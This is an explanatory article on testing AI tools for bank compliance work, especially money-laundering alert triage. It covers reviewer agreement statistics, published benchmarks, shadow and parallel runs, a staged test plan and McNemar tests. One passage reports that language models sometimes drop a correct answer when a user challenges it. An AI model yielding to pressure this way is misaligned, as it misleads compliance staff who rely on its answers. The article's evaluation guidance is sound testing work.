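They gave the same answer on 960 alerts, so their raw agreement is 96%. Most of that agreement comes from closing alerts that almost anyone would close. Two people who each escalated 50 of the 1,000 alerts at random would agree on 90.5% of them on average, because both would escalate the same alert 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would close it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

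Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The reviewers did much better than chance, but of the 70 alerts that at least one of them escalated, they agreed on only 30. For the customers behind the other 40, the outcome depended on which analyst reviewed the alert.

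A known weakness of kappa is that it depends heavily on how common each answer is. If each reviewer had escalated 500 of the 1,000 alerts and they had still disagreed on 40, raw agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. A team can therefore raise its kappa just by testing on a more balanced set of cases.

In *AStockArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that make investment decisions, two sets of labels for the same 1,293 records matched 94.43% of the time, but kappa was only 0.483 because one label dominated. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.938 on the same labels. In the alert example, AC1 would be about 0.96. A writer can make the reviewers look better or worse by choosing which statistic to quote, so a report should also print the table of counts.

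Agreement should also be shown separately for each kind of case. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), annotators sorted news articles by whether they dealt with inflation. The annotators all agreed on 77% of the articles that the majority judged irrelevant, but on only about 20% of the articles that the majority judged to be about inflation. If alerts follow the same pattern, a high overall figure could hide frequent disagreement about suspicious alerts.

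### Turning agreement into a baseline

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree, not which of them was right. Suppose adjudicators check the 70 alerts that at least one reviewer escalated. They uphold all 30 joint escalations, 14 of the 20 that only A made and 10 of the 20 that only B made, so 54 of the 70 alerts deserved escalation. A escalated 44 of those 54 (81%) and B escalated 40 (74%).

Both recall figures are too high if the reviewers missed some of the same alerts. To check, the adjudicators examine a random sample of 93 of the 930 alerts that both reviewers closed, and find one that deserved escalation. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 10 such alerts among the 930, and 64 alerts in total that deserved escalation. A's recall falls to 69% and B's to 63%. A tool that found 48 of the 64, or 75%, would beat A's revised recall but not A's original figure.

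One find in 93 closed alerts is weak evidence, and the true number of shared misses could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty. The bank should report the baseline as a range, which it can narrow by paying adjudicators to examine more closed alerts. Adjudicators should also examine any alert that only the tool escalated, because otherwise the comparison will not count what the tool found and both people missed.

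The baseline should count wrong escalations separately from missed cases, because they rarely do equal harm. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that wrongly finding an AI system compliant is especially harmful, since nobody then fixes the system. They call this error a false positive, but a bank would call the equivalent error, a wrongly closed alert, a false negative. Anyone comparing results across fields should check which outcome counts as "positive".

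### When experts still disagree

Some disagreement remains after careful review, and the remedy depends on its cause. One cause is unclear instructions. The annotators in *CTI2TTP* often disagreed about sentences that revealed an attacker's goal but not the technique. Some chose the most likely technique, and others left the label blank. The researchers used such patterns to improve the written guidelines and training examples. A bank could do the same if its analysts disagree about, say, whether an unanswered letter to the customer is enough to escalate.

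Another cause of disagreement is that some people are consistently stricter than others. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six legally trained people to judge documents against the EU AI Act on a five-point scale. One annotator scored 0.92 points low on average and another 0.60 points high. Removing both raised agreement from 0.651 to 0.786 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two people. The researchers were right to keep all the scores, because dropping people after seeing their answers makes any group look more consistent than it is. A compliance team should retrain reviewers whose scores are outliers, then measure agreement again on new cases.

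Experts can also disagree because the case supports more than one answer. Such disagreements are often settled by a vote. *RiskTagger* (2025), a system for labelling money laundering in cryptocurrency, used a majority vote for its final labels on the grounds that the judgement was subjective. Voting gives each case a single answer but leaves no record that the experts were split. A tool that sides with the minority on a 2–1 case then loses as much credit as one that gets an obvious case wrong.

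*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting each rater mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose two analysts both think an alert could reasonably be escalated or closed. If they have to choose, one may escalate and the other close, and the record shows a disagreement although they see the case identically. The record shows that they agree if they can mark both answers. The format can change which product wins a comparison. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models at rating toxic comments, the usual method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method.

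For alerts, the answer key could hold three values, "escalate", "close" and "either acceptable". The tool would get credit for either answer on the last group, and the test report would give the group's size. If the group covers 30% of the cases, almost any tool will score well, and the organisation needs a clearer policy before it adopts software. Someone in authority should also decide whether "either" is permissible. Where the law requires a bank to report an alert unless it can reasonably exclude laundering, an alert that two experienced investigators disagree about may deserve further investigation, whichever of them is right.

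Written answers need a different kind of answer key, because two good case summaries can share few words. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) lists up to five points that a correct answer to each of its questions must contain. In early trials, an automated grader using these lists matched the question writers' judgements better than one comparing each answer with a reference answer. The paper reports both the share of points covered and the share of questions with every point covered. For a case file, the second figure is usually more important, because a summary with four of the five key facts may lack the one that would have led to a report.

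### Published tests of AI on compliance work

Public benchmarks can help an organisation choose which products to try, but few of them measure the people those products would assist or replace.

The EQS trial mentioned earlier is one of the broadest. According to EQS Group's *AI in Compliance moves from hype to results* (October 2025), the company worked with a German association of compliance managers and used real and synthetic material. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.7% overall and GPT-5 scored 86.5%, but in data analysis GPT-5 scored only 62%, 26 points below Gemini. A human jury graded open-ended tasks such as drafting investigation reports, on which the best score was 67.4%.

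*EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* (EQS Group, May 2026) repeated the 120 tasks with four newer models. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 87.6%, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 87.4%, is too small to mean anything because one task is worth about 0.8 points. The larger change was in open-ended work, where scores rose by up to 17 to 18 points. GPT-5.4 also scored above 90% on each step of a simulated conflict-of-interest process, but EQS did not test the steps as one connected workflow, in which errors could add up.

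Neither announcement gives a score for compliance staff on the same tasks. EQS suggests that leading models are approaching a practical ceiling, but without a human score, nobody can tell whether a typical compliance officer would score below 87%, or whether some of the missing 13% comes from tasks on which experts would disagree. EQS has a commercial interest in showing that AI is ready for this work, though it published the weak results as well as the strong ones.

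The money-laundering test in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* is closer to a bank's daily work. Fixed rules caught 78% of the alerts that deserved escalation, but only 18% of the alerts they flagged deserved it. On a score that combines these two measures, trained models scored 0.51 and 0.56, compared with 0.29 for the rules. Language models used alone were not competitive at choosing which alerts to escalate, so a bank should not take a model's fluent case summaries as evidence that it can also make this choice.

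Marino and colleagues did collect human judgements, and their AIReg-Bench study shows how hard these are to interpret. They had a language model write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, because real documents are rarely public. Six annotators scored the extracts, three to each, from 1 to 5 for the probability that the extract complied with one article of the AI Act. Ten language models then scored the same extracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the annotators, within one point of their median on all but seven extracts.

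The model's kappa against the annotators' median was 0.863, using a version that penalises large gaps more heavily than small ones. This doesn't show that the model outperformed the lawyers, whose alpha was 0.651, because alpha measures how well individuals agreed with one another, while the kappa compares the model with a median that smooths out individual quirks. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the other two, and the model with the same pairs. The median can also hide a serious dispute. On one credit-scoring extract the annotators gave 1, 5 and 5, making the median 5, so a model that answered 1 would be counted as badly wrong even though one of the three experts agreed with it.

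Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the extracts above the human median and only 1.7% below it, and Marino and Lane consider errors in that direction the most serious. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its other results got worse. They describe the benchmark as a snapshot from September 2025, and there appear to be no published results on it for models released in 2026.

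More recently, Virgolin and colleagues ran a competition between May and August 2026. They wrote 110 open questions about the AI Act and used them to test five specialist assistants, four of them commercial. The entrants did not see the questions beforehand. Only two of the five assistants consistently beat general-purpose systems that anyone could buy or assemble. In a harder version of the test, a simulated user told the assistant that its answer might contain invented material and asked it to think again, and only the second answer counted. It is sensible to include this step when testing any tool that staff will question, because a language model sometimes abandons a correct answer when a user challenges it.

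The competition's results reveal little about the market as a whole, because the organisers approached about 50 companies, universities and individuals and only five took part. A language model graded the answers, and the assistants competed against other software, with no compliance officers answering the same questions. The answer key reflects the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. After the law changed in July, an assistant that correctly gave the postponed start date for high-risk systems would have been marked wrong.

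## Running the tool and the existing process side by side

Once a bank has measured its analysts and built an answer key, it can start testing a tool on its own work. It usually begins with past cases, where mistakes do no harm, and then runs the tool silently on live ones. It then lets the tool affect a small part of the work, with a person checking every answer, before extending its use. A parallel run, in which the old process and the new tool handle the same live cases, covers the silent stage and often part of the next one. Banks disagree about whether they still need parallel runs.

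### From past cases to live work

In a replay test, the bank runs the tool on past cases with recorded outcomes. This is cheap and can cover a year of alerts in a few days. It is also the easiest way to test the tool on rare cases, because the bank can pull every alert about a charity or a shipping company from the past five years.

Each customer's file must look as it did on the day of the alert. The current file may mention a police enquiry that began after the analyst's decision, which would reveal the outcome to the tool. The tester should therefore remove everything later than the alert, and test on a later period than the one the tool learned from. If newspapers reported a case, a language model may also have learned the outcome during training.

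What a bank can learn from a replay depends on the tool's task. A triage model sorts alerts that analysts have already examined, so the archive holds an outcome for nearly all of them, and the bank can count how many reported cases the model would have closed. A model that generates its own alerts will also flag customers nobody investigated. The archive has no outcome for these customers, and they may not be able to explain old transactions. A shopkeeper, for example, may not remember why she deposited €9,000 fourteen months ago. The Dutch Banking Association calls the share of old reports that a new model finds "partial recall", and also recommends testing samples of cases above and below the alert threshold.

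In shadow mode, the tool receives live cases while the existing process still makes the decisions. The bank records the tool's outputs but does not act on them. In a guest article for VentureBeat, Dhyey Mavani suggests comparing the two systems' inputs as well as their answers, because a sudden difference can point to a fault in the data pipeline. For example, if the cash-deposit records arrive at 2 a.m. but the new tool runs at midnight, the tool will do well in a replay, where all the records are present, but in live use every cash alert will come a day late, by which time the money may have left the account.

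Shadow mode does not show how staff will use the tool, because they do not see its answers. To learn that, the bank needs limited live use, in which the tool handles one region or one type of alert and a person checks every answer before it takes effect. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the Singapore bank OCBC learned from its analysts about a model for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. Early versions showed analysts a chart of the factors behind each score. The analysts found the charts slow to interpret, and good classification alone did not persuade them to adopt the system. A replay would not have revealed the problem with the charts, because they did not affect the model's accuracy.

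Analysts can miss errors even when they check every answer the tool gives. An analyst who first reads "close, explained by street festival" may look for reasons to agree, in which case the number of corrections will understate the number of errors. One remedy is to have analysts decide a random tenth of the cases before they see the tool's answer. If they escalate 6% of those alerts but only 3% of the rest, the tool is probably influencing them, and adjudicators can check which group of decisions was better. A tool that does well in a replay can still do poorly in a small live trial, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a model for checking welfare applications.

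When the bank extends the tool, it can replace the old system all at once or switch off the old rules one risk at a time. The second way is slower, but the bank can still compare the tool with the old rules. If cash alerts fall by half after the bank switches off its cash rules, while alerts on foreign transfers stay level under the old rules, the new tool probably caused the drop. Wider use brings in cases that were too rare to appear in the trial, but once the old process has stopped, the bank has nothing to compare the tool with. It should keep sending a random sample of cases through full human review and stay able to switch the old rules back on.

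### Making the comparison fair

Both processes should work from the same information at the same moment. Connecting them to one database isn't enough, because analysts can also phone the customer, which the tool usually cannot do. If the tool does triage, the bank should compare its output with the triage decision the analyst made before anyone contacted the customer, and compare final outcomes separately.

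The bank also has to define when two alerts count as the same finding. A rule may flag a café on 3 March for a large deposit, and the model may flag it on 9 March for a pattern of transfers. Matching these alerts by date would record one miss for each system. It is better to match by customer within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and to record separately which system flagged the customer first.

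The analysts who run the existing process must not see the tool's answers, or that process stops being independent. The people who investigate alerts for the comparison should not know which system raised them, so the bank should hide the tool's score and written explanation and mix both systems' alerts in one queue. Hiding the explanation makes investigations slower than in normal use, so the bank should measure time savings later, during limited live use.

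The tool's version has to stay the same while results are being counted, so that they describe one product. The version includes the software, the alert threshold, the instructions given to a language model and the lists the tool consults. In practice, the first weeks of a run turn up mistakes that someone has to fix. Luttrell (2026), in *What is parallel testing*, expects the two systems to differ at first and align more closely once configuration and tuning are complete. The bank can therefore begin with a tuning period whose results do not count, then freeze the version and start counting. If the vendor changes the model during the count, the count should start again.

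A run of two or three months will miss some kinds of work. Cash deposits rise around holidays, companies move money at the end of the financial year, and some frauds follow the tax calendar. A full-year run is rarely practical, but a bank can replay last year's peaks and choose live months that include at least one busy period. It can also estimate in advance how many cases of each rare type the run will produce. If alerts about charities arrive twice a month, a three-month run will produce about six, which is too few to judge how well the tool handles them, so the bank also needs past or invented charity cases.

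Staff should log every difference between the two processes. Mavani's list of what to record for any AI decision is a good start: the time, model version, input, output and, if possible, the reasons or confidence level. For a parallel run, the log also needs the old process's answer, the adjudicated answer and the cause of the difference. Luttrell gives three possible causes: better coverage of the risk, a configuration mistake or a limit in the data. She accepts that a bank will not fix every gap, but expects it to review and explain each one. The log misses cases where both processes make the same mistake, so adjudicators should also check a random sample of cases that both closed, as they do for the human baseline.

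The hardest rule to write is who acts when only the tool raises an alert. In strict shadow mode nobody acts on the tool's output, but a bank whose records contain a credible sign of money laundering cannot leave it unread for three months while the run finishes. The practical answer is a small separate team that investigates these alerts within the normal deadline, files a report where the law requires one, and tells the regular analysts only what they need to know to handle the customer. The 2018 joint statement by US agencies reduces the risk of criticism for gaps in the old system, but it does not remove the duty to report.

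This team's capacity limits the size of the test. If the team can investigate 100 alerts a week and the tool produces 600, the bank will accumulate 500 unexamined alerts every week, which would look bad in any later inquiry. Before the run starts, the bank should use the replay to estimate how many alerts the tool will produce, and set the threshold to match the team's capacity. OCBC's model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts could investigate about 100. Zhang and colleagues report that a lower threshold would have produced more alerts than the analysts could handle.

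### Running the same case more than once

A language model may answer the same case differently on different runs. A single replay doesn't show this because each case gets only one answer. The tester should therefore run a few hundred cases at least ten times each, with the same version and settings, and count how often the decision changes.

If 180 of 200 cases get the same decision in all ten runs and 20 do not, the tool is unstable on at least 10% of the cases. The true share is probably higher, because a case whose decision changes one time in twenty still has a 60% chance of getting the same decision in all ten runs (0.95¹⁰). If experts also disagreed about the unstable cases, the tool should probably send such cases to a person. If the unstable cases include obvious money laundering, some launderers would escape by chance, and the bank should not let the tool close alerts at all.

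Repeated runs can also serve as a safeguard in live use. The bank can run every alert three times and escalate it if any run recommends that. If the model escalates a suspicious alert in seven runs out of ten, this raises the chance of catching it from 70% to about 97% (1 − 0.3³), provided the runs are independent. It also takes more computing and produces many more false alarms. A harmless alert that the model escalates in one run out of ten would reach an analyst about 27% of the time.

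A model can reach the same decision on every run but give different reasons for it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* argues that the main value of a language model in this work is the cited evidence it gives investigators, who remain accountable for the outcome. If a model escalates an alert ten times but cites different transactions each time, an investigator who sees only one version may follow the wrong lead. Testers should compare the cited evidence across runs as well as the decisions.

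Stability is separate from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Models trained to rank alerts normally produce the same score for the same input, so a few repeat runs are enough to check their stability. If the scores do change, the likely cause is a fault in the data or the software.

### The case against parallel runs

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wants its industry to stop treating the parallel run as a standard step. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published in August 2025, the group calls the practice "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment". It prefers a proof of concept, a trial that measures the new model on historical data in a test environment.

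The group argues that banks' first monitoring software had to catch everything because it was almost their only means of finding suspicious customers. Banks now also have specialist investigators, data analysts who search for particular crimes, and better-trained branch staff. The old rules also produce many reports of little use to the police, some of which banks file mainly to protect themselves, so a new model that reproduced all these reports would be no improvement. The group therefore wants a bank to decide what it now expects from the system, then test for that. Its suggested measures include coverage of the most serious crimes, the range of risk indicators the model uses, precision, recall, and the quality of the resulting reports.

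Suppose the old system leads to 300 reports a year and the new one leads to 250, of which 100 concern customers the old one missed. The new system has therefore lost 150 of the old reports, and would score only 50% in a test of agreement. Someone has to read those 150 reports to find out whether the loss matters. If most of them concerned restaurants whose only peculiarity was taking a lot of cash, the police may be better off with the new system.

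The Wolfsberg Group accepts this. It considers it relevant how good the reports that the new model would miss are, and if banks believe another control would catch those cases, it wants them to confirm that. It also expects experts to rate a sample of the new alerts. So it wants banks to compare the old and new outputs, but on historical data and without making agreement the goal.

The Dutch Banking Association similarly says that a parallel run is "not a default requirement". It considers a rule of "no SAR left behind", under which the new system must find every case the old one reported, unrealistic. The new system has to show a net improvement, for example by leading to more reports in total or missing fewer cases for the same amount of work. But a net improvement can hide a serious loss. A model that finds 80 more mule accounts but misses all 15 cases of laundering through false trade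 invoices that the old system found still shows a net gain of 65 cases. The Dutch banks guard against this by asking analysts to sort the missed cases by type of risk and check that no type is over-represented.

### What only live running can reveal

Neither association says much about faults that arise between the test environment and the live system. People who prepare historical data usually remove duplicates and fill gaps, so a replay tests the model on cleaner records than it will get in use. A replay also sets no limit on how long the model takes. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a collection of case studies from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor, describes a digital bank's tool that compares new customers' photographs with a store of suspicious images. The first trial version took five to seven days to search a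 million images, far too slow for someone opening an account on a phone. The bank eventually cut this to between one and three seconds. Timing a trial can reveal a delay like this, but delays caused by other live systems appear only when those systems are running.

Luttrell argues that running both systems on the same live data lets a bank check the data and the workflow without disrupting its operations, and gives staff time to learn. She recommends a longer overlap for higher-risk activities. She works for Abrigo, which sells software to banks. The supervisory guidance she cites, SR 11-7, was withdrawn two months after her article appeared, but the benefits she describes do not depend on it. The two bankers' associations also have an interest, since their members would save time and money if supervisors accepted less testing. The Wolfsberg Group complains that overlapping reviews already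 delay new models by months.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a bank can run both systems on live data and still judge the new one by new measures. The objection to requiring the new system to produce the same alerts as the old one is strong for models that look for new kinds of behaviour, but much weaker for tools that do an old task faster.

| Tool | What a replay can establish | What live running adds | Should it agree with the old process? |
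|---|---|---|---|
| Triage model that closes alerts | Most of its accuracy, because past alerts have outcomes | Missing or late data | Yes, on alerts that deserved escalation |
| Model that generates alerts | Whether it finds cases already reported | Fresh investigations of customers nobody had examined | Only in part |
| Sanctions screening | Whether it catches known names and spelling variants | Speed, and whether list updates arrive | Yes, on every true match |
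| Tool that collects audit evidence | Whether it finds the right records | Late, missing or outdated records | Yes, almost always |
| Language model that drafts case files | Whether the facts are correct and complete | Whether investigators notice its errors | On the facts, but not the wording |
| Agent that carries out several steps | Little beyond its first steps | Most of the evidence | On the result and on which steps it may take |

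A shadow run of a triage model adds little work because analysts are already reviewing all the alerts, so there is no good reason to skip it, even after an excellent replay. With a model that generates alerts, analysts have to investigate each new alert, so the Wolfsberg Group's concern about wasted effort applies more strongly. A shorter run to check the data feeds and investigate a sample of the new alerts may be enough.

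Agents are hard to test by replay or in shadow mode. An agent that handles conflict-of-interest disclosures may need to ask an employee for a missing contract. In a replay nobody answers, and in shadow mode the agent must not send the request, so the test stops at the first step that needs a reply. The organisation can write made-up replies for a set of test cases, but it will learn most from limited live use in which a person approves each message and each change to a record.

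### What banks have published

Published trials with usable numbers are rare. The OCBC study by Zhang and colleagues is one of the more detailed, and the bank's own staff did the measuring. They trained the model on earlier data and first tested it on four consecutive weeks in December 2025. At the chosen threshold, precision was 91% and recall 82%. Both figures cover only reviewed cases, so recall leaves out any mule whom nobody had examined.

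They then compared a month of live use with the old system, a set of five rule-based reports.

| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules per month (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |

The number of confirmed mules roughly doubled while false alarms fell from about 82 to 33, an improvement that is probably too large to be an accident. But this was not strictly a parallel run. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as the system in production before the model, and they do not report how both performed on the same customers in the same month. Part of the increase in confirmed mules could therefore come from a rise in mule activity. We also cannot tell from the figures how many mules the model missed that the old rules would have caught, which is the first thing a log of differences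 would show.

The analysts who confirmed the alerts also saw the model's explanations, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may influence an analyst's judgement. If they did so here, the 89% is too high, but measuring by how much would require a set of alerts that analysts judged without seeing the explanations.

The bank was more careful when it chose a language model to write the narratives. Independent evaluators rated three models without knowing which model wrote which narrative, and the winner averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. All three sometimes exaggerated how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold. The test used only 20 alerts, all about confirmed mules, so it could not show how persuasive the model's narratives are when the customer is innocent. Those narratives are the errors most likely to mislead an analyst.

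The HKMA describes a larger but less transparent example. A global bank piloted an AI monitoring system in about 2021–2022 and launched it in 2023. It reduced false positives by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. The HKMA does not state who measured this, over what period or on which cases, and it published the example to encourage other banks to adopt AI. The bank had to convince several regulators that detection would be at least as good as before, and other banks should expect regulators to ask the same of them, whatever new measures they choose.

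Other results measure speed but not the quality or accuracy of the work. In the first phase of an HKMA programme for testing generative AI, banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30% to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*.

### Runs that never end

A regional bank in the HKMA's collection keeps its old transaction monitoring running permanently. One model ranks its alerts, and a second adds a risk score based on the customer's wider behaviour. The bank chose this design deliberately, but many organisations end up with two systems because nobody decided when the test would finish.

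*Uh-Oh, You Built a Compliance Automation Tool & Everybody Hates It* (Sharma, 2026) describes how this happens. It covers the automation of routine controls, such as checking that staff completed their training, which Sharma has run at large technology and financial companies. The people who used to collect the evidence by hand rarely object openly to the new tool. They ask to run their own process beside it "for one more cycle", and months later they are still running both. Auditors prolong this by asking for the "real" evidence behind the automated output. The organisation ends up doing more work than it did before it had the tool.

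Some of this caution is reasonable. The staff know which records tend to be wrong, and auditors are right to ask whether an automated log proves that a control worked. A log can show that a manager approved 200 access rights on time, but not whether she reviewed them. Sharma recommends letting the staff help define a correct result and showing auditors sample outputs before the first audit. In most programmes he led, about two-thirds of the controls were suitable for full automation, and he started with the high-volume ones that have a yes-or-no answer.

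His main remedy is an exit criterion agreed before the run begins, such as three consecutive cycles in which the automated output matches the manual output with no material discrepancies. This is easy to understand and hard to dispute afterwards, but the organisation has to define "cycle" and "material". A cycle might be a day or a quarter, so three could take three days or nine months. "Material" needs examples, such as a missing approval (material) and a different date format (not material). Three clean cycles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a tool with a 30% chance of a material discrepancy in each cycle would still pass about one time in three (0.7³).

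Sharma's criterion, "matches the manual output", works only if the manual output is correct. That suits training records, where an employee either finished the course or did not. With money-laundering alerts, a tool would fail the test if it found customers the analysts had missed, so the bank should instead compare the tool's output with results that adjudicators have checked.

### A model test plan

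The plan below is for a bank with about 2,000 alerts a month that wants a triage model to close the harmless ones. The percentages and periods are illustrative, and a bank should set its own based on its human baseline and the harm a missed case could do. It should also calculate in advance how many cases it needs to support each figure. In the third stage, the bank mixes some seeded cases (test cases with a known right answer) in with the real ones, and each seeded case carries a wrong recommendation from the tool.

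| Stage | Pass | Extend | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay:** 12 months of past alerts, with files as they stood on the alert date | The tool passes on at least 95% of the alerts that led to a report, and at least 85% for each main type of risk | One type falls short for a known reason: adjust the tool once and retest on unused cases | The tool still falls short in the retest |
| **Shadow mode:** all new alerts, with the version frozen | Three consecutive monthly cycles with complete data, every difference explained, and no larger a share of deserving alerts wrongly closed than by analysts | A fault appears that the bank can fix: fix it and restart the count, at most twice | A third fault appears, or nine months pass without three clean cycles |
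| **Limited live use:** one region for three months, with a person approving every closure | Analysts catch at least 80% of the seeded errors, and the average time per alert falls by at least 20% | Analysts catch 60–79%: improve the screen or the training and repeat once | Analysts catch fewer than 60%, the repeat fails, or the tool saves too little time |
| **Wider use:** one more type of alert each month, with random checks of closed alerts | Errors in the sample stay within the agreed limit for three months, and routine human review of that type ends on a named date | The sample is too small to tell: enlarge it and add no new types meanwhile | Errors exceed the limit: restore human review the same day and recheck closures since the last good sample |

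One named person, other than the person who bought the tool, should have the authority to decide at each stage. The plan should also set a default in case that person makes no decision by the deadline. If the default is to keep running both systems, the side-by-side run may never end. If it is to switch off the tool and keep the old process, the people who want the tool have a reason to produce the evidence on time.

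Some events should stop a run at once, whatever the percentages. They include customer data reaching someone who should not have it, a tool in shadow mode changing a live record, and a fault stopping alerts from reaching analysts. The bank should list these events before the run and give the analysts on duty the power to stop the tool without asking permission.

Organisations outside banking often have too few cases for this plan. A manufacturer that receives 30 conflict-of-interest disclosures a month would collect 90 in a three-month run, perhaps four of them serious. It would learn more by running the tool on several years of past disclosures and a set of difficult invented ones, then doing a short live run to check that the forms arrive complete and reach the right reviewer. With so few cases, it can have a person read every disclosure indefinitely, provided it does not count that time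 as savings.

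## Calculating what the comparison shows

A parallel run gives a bank two decisions on every alert, one from the tool and one from its analysts. The bank has to work out from these whether the tool catches more of the cases that deserve attention than the analysts do, and how many such cases both miss. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but some of the figures look more certain than they are.

The calculations below use one invented example. A bank's analysts and a triage tool each decide the same 10,000 alerts, without seeing each other's answers. The analysts escalate 400 alerts and the tool escalates 500, including 320 that both escalate.

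| | Tool escalates | Tool closes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff escalate | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Staff close | 180 | 9,420 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool and the staff agreed on 9,740 alerts, or 97.4%. Like overall accuracy, this figure is a poor guide, because a tool that closed every alert would still agree with the staff on 9,600, or 96%. Cohen's kappa is about 0.70 here, but neither figure shows whether the tool or the staff were right about the 260 alerts on which they disagreed.

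### Precision and recall among the known cases

To find out who was right, senior reviewers adjudicate all 580 alerts that the staff or the tool escalated.

| Escalated by | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 320 | 300 | 20 |
| Tool only | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| Staff only | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 580 | 410 | 170 |

The tool escalated 500 alerts, of which 360 were justified, a precision of 72%. The staff escalated 400, of which 350 were justified, a precision of 87.5%. The tool found 87.8% of the 410 alerts now known to be justified (360 ÷ 410), and the staff found 85.4% (350 ÷ 410).

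These recall figures are probably too high because they leave out any justified alerts that both closed. The Wolfsberg Group's definition of recall has the same limitation, because it counts only "all known instances of suspicious activity".

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because doctors mostly check the patients who test positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan appears to detect 91% of cases (50 of 55). Scaling up both groups to account for the patients without biopsies lowers the figure to 57%.

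The comparison between the tool and the staff is more robust. The tool found 360 justified alerts and the staff found 350, so the tool's recall is about 1.03 times theirs however many cases both missed, because the unknown total cancels out. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests in nonblinded randomized paired screen‐positive trials* that a study which checks only positive results can estimate the ratio between two tests' recall, but not the recall of either test. A bank that adjudicates only escalated alerts can therefore conclude that the tool finds about as many suspicious customers as the staff do, but not that it finds 88% of them.

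Some medical studies also report absolute figures. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* did so when comparing three screening tests, on the grounds that a woman who was negative on all three almost certainly did not have the disease. A bank should be cautious about assuming that an alert closed by both its staff and its tool was almost certainly a false alarm, particularly if the tool learned from the staff's decisions.

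### Testing whether the difference could be chance

The tool found ten more justified alerts than the staff did. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two yes-or-no decisions on the same cases, shows whether a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 60 justified alerts that the tool alone found and the 50 that the staff alone found. It ignores the 300 that both found, since these don't help show which is better. If the tool and the staff were equally good, each of the 110 alerts would be as likely to have been found by the tool as by the staff.

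chi-squared = (60 − 50)² ÷ (60 + 50) = 100 ÷ 110 = 0.91

This gives a p-value of about 0.34, which means that a tool and a staff of equal ability would produce a gap of ten or more in about one trial in three. This trial therefore does not show that either is better at detection. With 110 such alerts, the p-value would fall below the usual limit of 0.05 only if the split were at least 66 to 44.

The comparison also doesn't show that the tool and the staff are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in known recall runs from about 3 percentage points in the staff's favour to 7 in the tool's. If the tool's real advantage were the size seen here, the bank would need about 86,000 alerts to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

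Often the bank only needs the tool to be not much worse than its staff. It can set the largest drop in performance it would accept, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. Van de Ven and colleagues try margins of 0.90 and 0.95, meaning that the new test must find at least 90% or 95% as many cases as the old one. In the example, the 95% interval for the ratio of the tool's recall to the staff's is about 0.97 to 1.09, so the tool would pass with either margin. The bank has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards someone can always find one that the tool meets.

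The result of McNemar's test is much clearer for false alarms. The tool wrongly escalated 120 alerts that the staff did not, and the staff wrongly escalated 30 that the tool did not, so chi-squared is (120 − 30)² ÷ 150 = 54 and the p-value is far below 0.001. The bank can be confident that the tool, at its present threshold, raises more false alarms than the staff.

The test has several versions, which can give different results when there are few cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 21 children in which eight changed status after a transplant, seven in one direction and one in the other. The simple version above gives a p-value of 0.034 and the traditional "exact" version gives 0.070, so whether a researcher could claim a finding depends on the version used. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p version,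 which stayed within its intended error rate in all 9,595 situations they examined and can be calculated in a spreadsheet. They advise against ever using the exact version because it is too cautious. For the 60 and 50 in the example, the mid-p version also gives about 0.34, but a bank that compares only a dozen charity alerts should state in its test plan which version it will use.

All these versions treat each alert as a separate piece of evidence. If 25 of the tool's 60 extra finds are accounts in a single network of money mules, the tool may have detected one thing, such as a shared telephone number, and been credited for it 25 times. In that case, it is safer to count the network once and repeat the test.

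### Sampling the alerts that both closed

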